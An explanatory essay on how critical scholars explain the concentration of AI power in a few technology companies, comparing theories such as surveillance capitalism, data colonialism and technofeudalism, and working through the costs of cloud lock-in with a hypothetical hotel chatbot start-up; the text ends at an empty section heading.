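# How critical scholars explain the concentration of AI power in a few technology companies

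## Who the critics are and what they mean by concentrated power

Critical scholars of AI are researchers, mostly in media, communication, information and science studies, who ask who owns AI systems, who benefits from them and who is harmed by them. Many of them argue that a handful of very large technology companies control what anyone needs to build or sell advanced AI, and that this control gives the companies power over markets, research and public life. They chiefly mean Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (which owns Google) and Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram), which they and many journalists call Big Tech. The critics' approach belongs to political economy, the study of how ownership, markets and political power shape one another.

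### What it takes to build a large AI model

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. The model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it by repeatedly comparing its predictions with the real continuations in an enormous quantity of text and adjusting the parameters to reduce the error. This technique, called deep learning, needs hardware that can do many calculations quickly and at the same time, as the AI Now Institute's *Compute and AI* explains. Most researchers concluded that models improve with scale, so each generation of models needed more calculation than the last.

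Compute is the usual word for the processing capacity that thousands of specialised chips provide together in data centres, which also need land, cooling and a great deal of electricity. Developers need compute to train a model and again whenever somebody uses it, because every answer takes fresh calculation. Few developers own enough data centres, so most rent from a cloud platform, a service that hires out computing, storage and software over the internet.

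Kak and Myers West (2023), in *AI Now 2023 Landscape*, cited outside estimates of 20 million dollars in computing costs to train PaLM, a Google language model, and 3 million dollars a month to run ChatGPT. Those figures are now out of date. By 2025 Meta was putting 65 billion dollars into AI infrastructure, according to the AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*. A single training run and a whole company's building programme are not directly comparable, but Meta's spending gives a better idea of what it costs to stay among the leaders.

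Besides money and chips, developers need data, both text from the public web and large companies' records of what their users do. They also need engineers who can make thousands of chips work on one job, and such engineers are scarce. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* lists data, computing power and skilled people as the inputs that give a few private companies their advantage in AI research.

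AI start-ups also need customers. Google can place its Gemini model in front of everyone who uses its search engine, and Microsoft can add its Copilot assistant to office software that businesses already pay for, while a start-up has to find its own users. A US court found that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, the government asked for Google to sell its Chrome browser, and OpenAI then offered to buy it. In *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) take the offer as a sign that AI start-ups cannot reach people at scale without Big Tech's infrastructure.

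The AI stack is the name for these layers of inputs and products, from the ground up:

| Layer | What it supplies | One company there |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals | Raw materials, such as the pure quartz that chipmaking requires | Sibelco |
| Chip manufacture | Finished chips, made to other companies' designs | TSMC |
| Chip design | The processors that train and run models | Nvidia |
| Cloud and data centres | Compute for rent | Amazon |
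| Models | The trained systems themselves | OpenAI |
| Applications | Products that people and businesses use | Microsoft |

Some companies occupy several layers. Google designs chips, rents out compute, trains models and owns products with a vast number of users. Others hold one layer and buy the rest. CoreWeave, a newer cloud company in which Nvidia has invested, promised to ease the shortage of compute. When it prepared to sell shares in 2025, its financial documents showed heavy debt and, the AI Now Institute notes, an almost complete reliance on customers it was trying to compete with, such as Microsoft.

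### The fields behind the critique

The political economy of communication developed through the study of broadcasting. From the late 1960s, the American scholar Herbert Schiller asked who owned television networks and satellites, and how US commercial and military interests shaped what people in other countries watched. Vincent Mosco, a sociologist in Canada, later extended this work to computer networks and cloud computing, asking who controls them and who profits from them.

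Platform studies began as research on the internet and social media. Its leading figures include José van Dijck, Thomas Poell and Anne Helmond, all at Dutch universities, and they wanted to know what happens to a newspaper or a musician who can reach an audience only through another company's system. Helmond defines a platform, in Utrecht University's *What are platforms?*, as a digital system that connects different groups, organises their dealings and sets the conditions for them. Platformisation is the process by which a whole sector comes to organise itself around a platform company's tools, data flows and rules. The word has spread so widely that Helmond (2026), in *The Platformization of Everything*, complains of writers who use it as a synonym for digitisation. Scanning a hospital's paper files is digitisation, but the hospital becomes part of a platform when it rebuilds its record-keeping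 to fit one cloud company's software and terms.

Poell (2020), in *Three Challenges for Media Studies in the Age of Platforms*, argues that the old way of measuring media concentration no longer works. The paper uses an example from 2017, when large advertisers boycotted YouTube after finding their advertisements beside extremist videos. Google responded by letting advertisers exclude broad categories of content, and some makers of satirical and news videos, who had played no part in the dispute, lost over 80 percent of their advertising revenue. YouTube has plenty of competitors among video sites, but its owner also runs the most popular search engine, the leading advertising network and the dominant mobile operating system, and a change to any of them can alter what a video earns or who finds it. Poell therefore wants researchers to examine all of the company's connected businesses together.

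Scholars in information studies, and in the newer field of critical AI studies, had been asking who collects data about people, who sorts them into categories, and whose labour and materials AI systems use. Kate Crawford's book *Atlas of AI* (2021) traced AI's dependence on mines, warehouses and poorly paid workers. Meredith Whittaker, who had worked at Google, wrote about technology companies' hold on research. Drawing on Whittaker, Brennan and colleagues write that it became clear around 2012 that applying more data and computing power to existing algorithms could bring large gains, and that the technology giants, which already had both, moved quickly to extend their lead and hire the talent.

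Crawford and Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute in 2017, and it is now the most prominent advocate of this critique in American policy. From 2021, several of its members advised the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer protection agency. The institute both does research and campaigns for particular laws, so its reports are best read as the work of a party to the dispute.

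These fields now share an interest in infrastructure. In *The Political Economy of AI as Platform*, van der Vlist, Helmond and colleagues (2024) place themselves in an "infrastructural turn" from speculating about what AI may one day do to examining the supply chains, investments and forms of ownership behind systems already in use. They see AI less as a product like ChatGPT than as a technical foundation for many other products, and they think whoever runs that foundation deserves the closest study.

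### Three meanings of concentration

"Concentration" can mean a large market share, other people's dependence on a company's systems, or influence over politics and knowledge. Critics switch freely between these meanings, but evidence for one does not establish the others.

Economists usually start with market share. By this measure, a market is concentrated when a few sellers make most of the sales, which anyone with the sales figures can check. Defining the market is harder, because the list of leading companies is different for chatbots, models, chips and rented compute.

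Dependence concerns how well others could manage without the company. Nieborg, Poell and colleagues, in *Introduction to the special issue on Locating and theorising platform power*, treat power as a property of unequal relationships rather than something a company holds. A very large platform can set rules that suit itself and its favoured users, while a small one has to accommodate everyone. Infrastructural power is this ability to set terms for those who cannot work without one's systems. It goes with lock-in, where changing supplier costs so much that customers stay even on worse terms. Helmond gives the example of an organisation that is tied to one cloud provider and has to accept whatever price the provider sets.

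Technology companies' influence over politics and knowledge reaches people who may never have been their customers. Nieborg and colleagues borrow a distinction from political science between instrumental power, the use of money and other resources to sway political outcomes, and structural power, the ability to shape the surroundings in which a company operates. One of their examples is Meta lobbying against ByteDance, the Chinese owner of its rival TikTok, on geopolitical grounds. Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government* cites technology leaders' front-row seats at President Trump's second inauguration as a sign of their place in a ruling coalition. The seating is evidence of access, but it isn't enough to show that the leaders changed a government decision. *From the Platform Society to the AI Society* argues that social media companies governed what people could see, whereas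 the makers of language models shape what people can say and think. This theoretical claim is much harder to test than a claim about market share.

Amazon's position in 2025 shows that a company can have power in one of these senses without having it in another. Amazon had made only some initial effort to develop its own models, so it would hardly have featured in a ranking of model developers. Yet Anthropic, one of the leading developers, had taken several rounds of investment from Amazon and had partnered with it for the compute to train and run its models. Anthropic therefore depended on Amazon, even though Amazon had little share of the market for models. That dependence came from Amazon's large share of a different market, cloud computing, which is why the critics want to look at the whole stack. Determining whether Amazon could also sway a legislature or steer a field of research would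 take lobbying records or publication data.

Groups that sell no AI, such as trade associations, can also have influence. In September 2022 ten industry associations, led by the software trade body BSA, published a statement opposing legal liability for the developers of general-purpose AI under the European Union's planned AI Act. Kak and Myers West criticise the statement for relying on a caricature of how such models work. The statement is evidence that the industry tried to shape the law, but showing that it succeeded would require separate evidence.

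One kind of power often feeds another. According to Nieborg and colleagues, money from a central market position pays for infrastructure, infrastructure draws in more users, and political influence grows considerably once a company has become a gatekeeper. They also warn against "one-sided, monolithic understandings" of platform power, in which the companies appear all-powerful everywhere. They ask for case studies of who depends on whom and for what, but not all of the critics' writing meets that standard.

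Safety researchers, who study how advanced AI could cause catastrophe, also worry about concentrated power. They mainly fear that a small group could use extremely capable future systems to take or keep control of a country or more, whereas the critics start with ownership and dependence that already exist.

### From "no AI without Big Tech" to *Artificial Power*

In April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, AI Now put the critics' case into its best-known form: "There is no AI without Big Tech." Kak and Myers West argue that large-scale models require data and computing that only the best-resourced companies can afford to sustain, and that even if costs fall, those companies will keep the lead that early experience gave them. This argument is narrower than the quotation, which is literally false because plenty of people train small models on their own machines.

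They name three advantages. Companies that track the most behaviour have the most data for consumer products. Companies that own computing infrastructure can rent it to everyone else and set conditions. They cite Microsoft, which had threatened to restrict access to its Bing search data for customers building potential rivals to GPT-4, OpenAI's model at the time. The third advantage is geopolitical, because politicians who see a race with China come to treat the companies as national assets that they should help rather than restrain.

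Start-ups, in this account, were "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech", renting its servers and usually competing to be bought by it. They did rent the servers, but the prediction about buyers has held up less well, because OpenAI and Anthropic became giants without being bought. Brennan and colleagues returned to the question in June 2025 and concluded that the key players had not changed much. They listed Microsoft, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, OpenAI "(backed by Microsoft)" and Anthropic "(backed by Amazon and Google)". Half of these six fall outside Big Tech as usually defined, so the claim of continuity depends on how much control a backer has.

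The 2025 report also covers much more than markets. Brennan and colleagues argue that the people who run these companies use AI to justify remaking society, by raiding citizens' data in the name of government efficiency, redesigning jobs in ways that devalue human skill, and turning energy systems over to data centres. They care less about whether ChatGPT is useful than about whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society. They chose the title *Artificial Power* to convey both that the companies have used AI to cement their power and that this power is inflated and open to disruption.

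Brennan and colleagues wrote that no profitable use of AI existed or was even on the horizon, but AI companies' sales have since grown enormously. This weakens their argument that the power is hollow. It does little to weaken their argument that the power is real, and may even strengthen it, because cloud companies collect a fee for the computing behind every query whether or not the model's developer makes money.

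Communication scholars made similar arguments in the same year. *Is Another AI Possible?* (Rahman, 2025), a paper from the University of Pennsylvania's communication school, describes an industry that is controlled by a few corporations, reinforces older patterns of inequality, exploits data and labour, and damages the environment. *Three Challenges for Media and Communication Studies in the Age of AI* (Poell, 2025), a short commentary published in December, updates the 2020 essay for generative AI, which produces text and images.

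Poell's earlier list of challenges consisted of media concentration, content regulation, and the difficulty of building public alternatives to commercial platforms. In the new list, Poell locates concentration in the cloud infrastructure that companies use to train, deploy and scale large models, and asks who does the work in this economy, who supplies the data and who keeps the value. The commentary includes both American and Chinese technology companies among the owners of that infrastructure, whereas AI Now looks mainly at the United States.

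The focus has shifted from content regulation to the gap between hype and practice. Sweeping stories about a global AI race or artificial general intelligence (AI that would match people at every kind of task) influence policy and investment. Poell thinks these stories hide how differently people around the world build and use AI systems, and so calls for studies of particular places, much as the platform scholars had called for studies of particular platforms.

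Critical scholars are still looking for alternatives. Poell favours smaller models, run by public or non-profit bodies, that suit local needs and use carefully chosen data, but concedes that structural limits make it hard for them to grow.

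## Theories of where the companies' power comes from

Critical scholars mostly agree that Big Tech is powerful but disagree about why. Some trace its power to personal data and others to ownership of computing infrastructure, while a few think the companies no longer operate under capitalism. The disagreement matters in practice because a law against collecting personal data, for example, would do little to restrain a company that makes its money by renting out chips.

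An imaginary case makes the theories easier to compare. A small company sells a customer-service chatbot to a chain of hotels. It has no language model of its own, so it pays a large developer for each answer and adds the hotels' prices and cancellation rules. The developer runs the model on a cloud platform's chips. The chatbot answers guests within seconds, even at midnight, and the hotels employ fewer people to answer the telephone. The theorists would disagree about who is exploited, what the powerful party owns, where its profit comes from and what would end the arrangement.

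### Theories that start from data

Shoshana Zuboff, a retired professor at Harvard Business School, developed the best-known theory, that of surveillance capitalism. Zuboff (2019) dates this form of capitalism to Google in 2001. Google already used logs of people's searches to improve its search engine, so the data benefited the users who produced it. After the dot-com crash, investors pressed the company for revenue, and it began using the logs to work out which advertisements would interest which people. Zuboff calls the data that a company collects beyond what its service needs "behavioural surplus". Companies use software to turn this surplus into predictions of what people will do, which they sell to advertisers and other businesses. Better predictions require more data, so companies extend their collection from the web to homes and cars. They come to know a great deal about people who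 know little about them, and they take over people's right to decide what to reveal.

Google's revenue grew from 86 million dollars in 2001 to 3.2 billion in 2004. The timing fits Zuboff's account, although it doesn't show how much of the growth came from behavioural data.

One of Zuboff's examples is similar to the hotel chatbot. Amazon sold the technology behind its voice assistant, Alexa, to call centres for answering customers by telephone and text, and Zuboff sees Alexa's spread as a way to gather ever more behavioural surplus. In the hotel case, the guest would be exploited. The developer or cloud company would own the record of the conversation and the means of learning from it, and would profit later, perhaps by selling a travel insurer a prediction of who is likely to cancel. Zuboff thinks democracies could end surveillance capitalism by law, because it is an economic choice that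 digital technology does not require. Zuboff's later article, *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?* (2022), describes surveillance capitalism as "what happened when US democracy stood down".

In his 2022 essay *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*, the writer Evgeny Morozov compares Google with Spotify because he thinks Zuboff has misread Google's business. Spotify also studies its users and shows advertisements to those who don't pay, but it spent $10 billion on music licences between 2006 and 2018. In 2020 it lost $810 million, while Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned $41 billion. Google pays publishers nothing comparable for the pages it indexes, and Morozov considers this free material more important to its profits than personal data. A comparison of two companies can't settle the matter, and Morozov grants that personal data can make advertising more valuable. Zuboff's defenders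 can therefore reply that free content attracts the audience while behavioural data raise the price of reaching it.

That reply works for advertising but less well for the chatbot, because the hotels pay for the service and the developer can make money without selling predictions about guests. In a December 2025 interview excerpted in Briefly's *Shoshana Zuboff, philosopher*, Zuboff called AI a continuation of surveillance capitalism by new methods, "still based on theft" of personal data. But developers trained language models largely on published text, most of which they took without paying. Morozov's point about unpaid indexing describes that practice better than the idea of behavioural surplus does.

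In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), the communication scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias call the present order data colonialism. They argue that companies treat human life as a resource that is free for the taking, much as colonisers treated land. Verdegem's *Dismantling AI capitalism* (2022) draws on their work to describe how social relationships, conversation and shopping become data that companies can own and trade. Companies can use the data to sell predictions to advertisers, employers can use it to manage staff, and developers can use it to train models.

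In the hotel case, Couldry and Mejias would consider the guest exploited, and the receptionists too if their old replies were used to train the chatbot. The hotels would be taking part in the extraction along with the technology companies. In their view, profit arises wherever somebody turns life into data without paying for it, so a privacy rule for one company would not end the extraction. People would have to reject the assumption that their lives are available to be turned into data.

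One objection is that "colonialism" is the wrong word. Colonisers conquered territory, enslaved people and killed on an enormous scale, while a hotel guest who types a question suffers nothing of the kind. The word may therefore exaggerate the present harm and trivialise the past one. Couldry and Mejias answer that they are comparing the function of colonialism, the appropriation of resources on a vast scale, and not its forms or its violence. This defends the comparison reasonably well but the word less well, because "appropriation" would make the same point without suggesting conquest.

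The colonial vocabulary fits foreign control of a country's digital systems better than it fits what a company knows about a hotel guest. The French economist Cédric Durand, in *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?* (2025), sees a new kind of colonisation in countries that lack control of their digital systems, where unequal development goes with political subordination. Even Morozov, who dislikes borrowed historical labels, describes weaker European and Latin American countries as "all but colonized" by American companies.

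### From platforms to the AI stack

Nick Srnicek, who teaches digital economy at King's College London, gave data a more limited role in *Platform Capitalism* (2016). Because a platform company organises other people's dealings, it can also record them. It benefits from network effects, as the service becomes more valuable when more people join. Verdegem, a media scholar at the University of Westminster, describes the resulting loop, in which more users produce more data, the data improve the service, and the better service attracts more users. A company that is far enough ahead can then restrict access to its data and make it hard for users to leave, which Verdegem calls enclosure, after the fencing-off of common land.

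In this account, the model's developer can take advantage of the chatbot company as well as the hotel guest. Thousands of such companies build their products on the developer's system, and it can raise its fee when they have no alternative. Rules that made it easy to switch models would weaken the developer's position. One objection is that language models lack the network effects of a telephone service, since a hotel's chatbot does not become more useful when other hotels use the same model. The reply is that every conversation may still give the developer material for improving the model, but only if the developer is allowed to keep and use it.

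Verdegem's own theory, AI capitalism, adds skilled people and compute to data. It treats AI as a general-purpose technology, one that is widely used, keeps improving and makes other inventions possible, as electricity did. Whoever controls such a technology has influence far beyond one market. Like AI Now, Verdegem thinks that only the largest companies can afford all three inputs. Citing a market research firm, Verdegem reports that Apple had bought 29 AI companies since 2010, Alphabet 15 and Microsoft 13, largely for their staff. Amazon's stock-market value rose from $63 billion in 2010 to about $1.7 trillion in 2021.

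Verdegem also uses the economist Mariana Mazzucato's distinction between creating value, by producing new goods and services, and extracting it, by moving existing resources around and taking a disproportionate share of the gains. Verdegem regards the hotel case as extraction because the guest supplies data without meaningful consent or fair payment. In this account, the poorly paid workers who prepare training data are also exploited, and the chatbot company pays for access to compute it could never afford to build. Ending the arrangement would take public or collective ownership of what Big Tech now controls.

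Verdegem's diagnosis is more convincing as a list of the companies' advantages than as an explanation of their profits. Amazon's market value reflects what investors expected it to earn, and between 2010 and 2021 they were mainly valuing online shopping and cloud computing. OpenAI and Anthropic have both relied on Big Tech for inputs they lacked, so they are less of an exception to the list than they seem. Verdegem's 2022 article already described OpenAI as a former non-profit that corporate investors, including Microsoft, had come to dominate.

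That article also cites an essay in which Srnicek describes the AI giants as global rentiers, because smaller companies depend on the giants' hardware and the giants keep control over what happens on it. A rentier lives on rent, which in these debates means income from controlling something others need rather than from producing something.

Srnicek's *Silicon Empires* (2026) develops this observation into a fuller theory. According to Cerkez's (2026) review of the book, *AI interregnum*, Srnicek divides the AI stack into hardware, infrastructure, models and applications. Nvidia holds up to 92 percent of the market for graphics processors, the chips that do most AI calculations. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have about 64 percent of the cloud market. Competition is much stronger among models, which as many as 96 organisations released in 2023, and stronger still among applications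 such as the hotel chatbot.

Srnicek identifies four strategies for capturing profit from the stack, and each would put the chatbot company in a different position:

- Amazon's infrastructure strategy is to collect cloud rents from as many users as possible. Amazon would earn money from the chatbot whichever model it ran on.
- OpenAI's frontier strategy is to build the most capable general model and have everyone adapt it to their own purposes. OpenAI would want the chatbot company as a customer.
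- Google's conglomerate strategy is to supply tools for particular industries. Google might sell the hotels a finished chatbot and take the small company's business.
- Meta's open strategy has involved giving models away. The chatbot company would save the model fee, but it would still need somewhere to run the model.

These are typical forms of the strategies, and most companies combine them. Public Seminar (2026), another review of *Silicon Empires*, explains that a company cannot secure enough land, water, energy and minerals for its data centres without a state that protects supply chains, grants tax breaks and overrides local opposition. Srnicek therefore thinks that the companies' economic power also depends on an alliance with the state.

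The alliance is divided between Nvidia and others that sell infrastructure abroad, which favour open trade, and OpenAI and similar start-ups, which have more to gain from restricting foreign access to American chips. Srnicek uses this split to explain why the second Trump administration first banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and then allowed them. President Trump's unpredictability would also explain the reversal, and the reversal alone is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right. China offers a clearer example of a state overruling its technology companies. From late 2020 its government imposed antitrust fines, blocked mergers and stopped a $34 billion share sale by the financial company Ant Group. Srnicek therefore sees the American alliance as fragile and thinks politics could still undo it.

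Cerkez reports that AI development has relied on promises and large investments without much profit, and that developers keep undercutting one another's prices. This is a problem for Srnicek's account, because a company that can't charge enough to cover its costs doesn't look like a successful rentier. Srnicek can answer that low prices hurt the developers, while all of them still pay the owners of chips and data centres. This answer holds only if cloud companies charge more than their chips and data centres cost them, which they may not manage if they build too many.

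### Technofeudalism and the argument over rent

Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister, argues that Big Tech has replaced capitalism with technofeudalism. In *Big Tech are the new Soviets*, Varoufakis (2025) uses "cloud capital" to mean the algorithms, data centres and cables that work together to shape what people want. His main example is Amazon's shop, where an algorithm matches each buyer with a few sellers and Amazon then keeps up to 40 percent of the price. Sellers accept this because hardly anybody would find their products otherwise. Varoufakis compares Amazon to a feudal estate whose lord collects rent from those who work there.

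In *Quantity to Quality*, an interview in New Left Review, Varoufakis argues that factories and other conventional businesses still produce all the surplus value, Marx's term for what workers produce beyond the value of their wages. The owners of cloud capital then take a growing part of it as rent. He calls users "cloud serfs" because their posts and clicks improve the owners' algorithms without pay. Varoufakis traces the change partly to the 2008 financial crisis. Governments created 35 trillion dollars between 2009 and 2023 while cutting public spending, and investors poured money into Big Tech because weak demand gave them little reason to invest elsewhere.

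The guest would be a cloud serf in this scheme. The hotels and the chatbot company would be ordinary capitalists paying rent, and the surplus would come from their employees, such as the hotels' cooks and cleaners. The lord's power comes from owning cloud capital, so it would end only if somebody else owned that capital.

But Varoufakis's claim that cloud capital "produces nothing" except power over people doesn't fit the chatbot well, because the rented model answers questions that the hotels would otherwise have paid somebody to answer. Large cuts for powerful intermediaries aren't new either. American Affairs' *Technofeudalism versus Total Capitalism* points out that supermarkets have squeezed their suppliers for decades, and that French farmers were protesting about it in the 1960s. Varoufakis replies that rents are now so large that they deprive the rest of the economy of money to reinvest,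 but one company's fee of up to 40 percent isn't enough to show that.

Durand (2022) makes a more careful case in *Scouting capital's frontiers*, using the medieval historian Guy Bois's definition of feudalism. Under feudalism, people mostly produced on a small scale, and lords used political force to collect a levy from them. Durand agrees that small-scale production has not returned, since people now depend on one another's work more than ever, but argues that the levy has. People and businesses need the digital systems through which they coordinate their activities, and the owners' income from those systems is closer to a road toll than to the price of a product. Drawing on the economist Cecilia Rikap, Durand attributes the owners' position to a monopoly over knowledge, which requires vast data centres and cables.

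The chatbot company's fee would be such a toll. As more hotels sent their bookings and messages through the same system, its owner would learn more about the whole trade and become harder to avoid. Durand wants governments to act quickly against the companies' monopoly of knowledge and coordination, before public institutions hand over so much of their own work that they can no longer resist.

Morozov mainly objects that the technofeudalists mistake ordinary capitalist investment for rent-seeking. A landlord who owns a waterfall can collect rent from a mill without doing any work. Alphabet, by contrast, increased its research and development spending from 16.6 billion dollars in 2017 to 27.5 billion in 2020. Amazon spent 42.7 billion in 2020 and employed over a million people. Morozov asks why rentiers would invest and hire on this scale. In his view, Google uses expensive equipment to produce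 search results, gives them away and sells advertising beside them. He also cites Marx's argument that a company with no workers would still earn profit rather than rent, even though that profit would come from surplus value produced elsewhere in the economy.

Durand replied in 2022 that heavy investment and rent can go together, since a company can earn its position by innovating and collect rent afterwards. Competition does threaten digital companies. The social network MySpace was the most-visited website in the United States in 2006, before Facebook displaced it. Companies invest to avoid being displaced, but what they build also gives them control over others, and its scale is almost impossible for smaller rivals to match.

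Morozov renewed his criticism of the technofeudal theory in 2025 with an argument that applies directly to AI. As Durand summarises it, Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon had planned 320 billion dollars of AI infrastructure for that year and were fighting price wars over AI services. They sold other businesses the machinery those businesses needed, as Siemens does with industrial equipment. On this view, a chatbot company that buys from them is an ordinary customer, like a factory that buys a turbine, rather than a vassal.

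Durand answers that feudal lords also spent heavily on fortifications and wars to outdo one another, and that investment in the economy as a whole matters more. Private investment, net of wear and tear, collapsed in the euro area, Britain and the United States after 2008 and did not recover. Growth in output per hour has been slowing since the mid-1990s. Durand reads these figures as a sign that payments to Big Tech leave other businesses with less to invest, but admits that inequality, finance and government policy also play a part. The figures can't separate those causes. The slowdown in productivity also began before Google existed, and the figures stop in 2024, before most of the present building programme.

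This dispute is partly about words and partly about quantities. Economists usually define rent as what a supplier receives beyond the amount needed to keep it supplying. Suppose the chatbot company pays 60 dollars a month for the model and computing that serve one hotel. If the chips, electricity, staff and a normal return on the investment cost the suppliers 55 dollars, the rent is 5 dollars and Morozov's comparison with Siemens is apt. If they cost 20 dollars, the rent is 40 dollars and Durand's toll is the better description. Neither Durand nor Morozov offers such a calculation for AI services.

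Morozov and Varoufakis also disagree about the state. Morozov objects that the feudal comparison implies a weak government at the mercy of private lords, when American military spending and intelligence work helped create Silicon Valley. Varoufakis replies, in effect, that governments now depend on the companies, because they have moved archives, health data and military software onto rented clouds that they need in order to function. Jacobin's *How Big Tech Became Part of the State* (2025) describes the same disagreement over the technology billionaires at President Trump's inauguration, who could be seen as lords using the state to enrich themselves or as submitting to a government that had brought them under control. *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) takes neither side and locates power in the networks that connect financiers, companies and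 officials.

### Which theories fit companies that build data centres

Zuboff wrote that Google obtained data "at zero marginal cost", meaning that each additional piece cost it nothing. AI companies, by contrast, spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips and buildings. Surveillance capitalism is compatible with this spending, since somebody has to process the data, but the theory doesn't explain why a company would build so much capacity for other businesses to rent. Data colonialism doesn't explain this either. Verdegem's diagnosis, made before ChatGPT appeared, fits the spending better because compute is one of its main elements.

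Srnicek's *Silicon Empires* best fits the spending on data centres, because it explains why companies build them, who pays to use them and why the builders need the state. Varoufakis and Durand both include data centres in their accounts, but this spending weakens any picture of feudal lords living off assets they already have. Morozov had noticed earlier that by 2022 physical assets had become more important on the balance sheets of Google, Amazon and Facebook than ten or fifteen years before, and intangible ones such as patents relatively less important.

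The amount companies spend cannot settle the dispute between Durand and Morozov, since a company may build a data centre to serve its customers, to keep rivals out, or both. Two variations on the hotel case would separate the theories more clearly. In the first, the contract forbids anyone to reuse the guests' conversations. In the second, so many companies build data centres that compute becomes plentiful and cheap. The table shows what each theory implies for the large companies' profits in each variation.

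| Theory | Nobody may reuse the conversations | Compute becomes plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance capitalism | Profits fall sharply | Little change |
| Data colonialism | Profits fall sharply | Little change |
| AI capitalism | Profits fall somewhat | Profits fall somewhat |
| *Silicon Empires* | Little change | Cloud rents fall |
| Technofeudalism | Profits fall as users' unpaid work stops | Little change while the owner controls access |
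| Ordinary capitalism (Morozov) | Little change | Competition brings profits down |

For a chatbot that hotels pay for, scarce computing capacity is a more plausible source of profit than personal data. The developer charges for every answer and the cloud company charges for the computing, whether or not the guest reveals anything worth knowing. Personal data matter more in advertising, which brought in much of Alphabet's $41 billion in earnings in 2020 and so helped give it the money to build. Zuboff's theory can therefore fit a company's advertising business while Srnicek's fits the same company's cloud business.

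*Silicon Empires* and Morozov's account imply similar results in the table, so choosing between them would require evidence from prices. If developers and cloud companies keep undercutting one another, and the chatbot company can switch to a cheaper supplier at any time, it is buying machinery in a competitive market, as Morozov says. But low prices may also be a way to attract customers before they are locked in. In that case, prices would rise well above costs once the weaker suppliers had gone and the hotels' systems had become too dependent on one provider to switch.

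## How renting cloud computing creates dependence

A cloud company can raise its prices only until its customers find it cheaper to leave. Critical scholars argue that leaving gets harder in stages. A developer accepts free computing, builds with the provider's tools, stores its data there and starts selling through the provider's online marketplace. Each step usually helps the developer at the time and becomes a problem only when the developer wants to switch providers.

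### From free credits to the cost of leaving

A start-up's relationship with a cloud provider often begins with credits, which let new customers use a set amount of the provider's services for free. AI start-ups want credits because computing can use up most of their money. *Computational Power and AI* (Myers West and Vipra, 2023), a guide for the AI Now Institute, cites an investment firm's report that companies had spent more than 80 percent of their capital on compute. A start-up that couldn't afford its own chips had to get credits, make some other deal with a cloud company, or build on a hosted model from a company such as OpenAI, which itself had a cloud partner. The AI Now Institute reported that Oracle, which had about 5 percent of the cloud market, was offering AI start-ups credits worth several hundred thousand dollars.

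The start-up then writes its product with the provider's tools. Besides chips, a cloud platform rents out databases, security checks, speech recognition and hundreds of other services, many of which have their own commands. Software written for one company's database may need partial rewriting to work with another's. The *Cloud services market study final report* by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, lists this reworking of data and applications among the barriers to switching. Staff also become skilled in one cloud's tools and have to learn new ones if the company switches.

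Google and Amazon design their own chips, which can make it harder for customers to change clouds. All the large clouds rent out Nvidia's processors, so a company that uses those can find them elsewhere. But Luitse (2024), in *Platform power in AI*, found that developers could use Google's chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), only through Google Cloud, and that Google had optimised its free model-building software, TensorFlow, for the chip. Amazon's Inferentia and Trainium chips required either Amazon's Neuron software or SageMaker, its platform for building models. According to the AI Now Institute, some AI companies hesitated to use such chips for fear of lock-in. Developers also depend on Nvidia because they have built so much software around its CUDA programming system, but this doesn't prevent them from changing clouds.

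As the product attracts users, their records accumulate in the provider's storage. Moving them to another cloud can incur an egress fee, a charge for taking data out. *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, found that these fees are highest, relative to total cloud spending, for smaller customers and those that store a lot of data.

Providers also sell services in bundles, and many give discounts to customers who commit to spending a certain amount. Ofcom notes that the structure of these discounts can encourage customers to use a single cloud. Microsoft has a further advantage because many businesses already use its software. The CMA found that Microsoft can charge Amazon and Google more for some of this software than it charges some customers of its own cloud, Azure. A business that wants to run Windows Server on rented machines may therefore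 find Azure cheaper even if Amazon's machines are just as good.

Each of the three largest clouds also has a marketplace, where its customers can buy other companies' software ready to run on that cloud. A start-up that sells there can reach large businesses that already have an account. If the start-up moves its product to another cloud, it may have to keep a version running on the old cloud or give up those sales.

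### A hypothetical start-up

Suppose the company that makes the hotel chatbot stops paying a large developer for each answer. Instead, it adapts an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, and runs it on rented chips. A cloud provider gives the company $200,000 in credits (the figures here are invented). The monthly bill is $20,000 ($14,000 for chips, $3,000 for storage and $3,000 for the provider's database and monitoring tools), so the credits last ten months.

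In the eleventh month a rival offers the same service for $16,000. The chatbot company would save $4,000 a month, but it would first have to pay for the move.

| Cost of leaving | Amount |
|---|---|
| Egress fees on 50 terabytes of data, at 9 cents a gigabyte | $4,500 |
| Two engineers rewriting software for four months, at $12,000 a month each | $96,000 |
| Two months of the new cloud's bill while the old cloud is still running | $32,000 |
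| Testing the adapted model on different chips | $7,500 |
| Total | $140,000 |

At a saving of $4,000 a month, the company would need 35 months to recover the $140,000 cost of leaving, so it will stay if it plans only two years ahead. Spread over 24 months, that cost is about $5,800 a month. The provider can therefore charge up to about 36 percent more than the rival's monthly price of $16,000 before the company would gain by switching.

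The company may still have benefited from the arrangement. If it overpays by $4,000 a month, the extra payments will take 50 months to equal the value of its credits, and it might never have started without them. A rival cloud provider could also win its business by offering $140,000 in credits, enough to cover the cost of moving. Something similar seems to have happened with Runway, which makes AI tools for creative work. Amazon was its preferred cloud provider before Google invested in it, and the AI Now Institute describes that investment as part of Google's practice of turning start-ups into cloud customers.

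Egress fees make up only 3 percent of the chatbot company's cost of leaving. A video company with 2,000 terabytes would pay $180,000 at the same rate, so abolishing the fees would help it far more. The chatbot company's main cost is the engineers' time. In *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), the CMA expects AI coding agents to make switching less work, "at least to a degree". If they halved the engineers' time, the total would fall to $92,000 and the move would pay for itself in 23 months, within the company's two-year horizon.

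### What the providers' documents show

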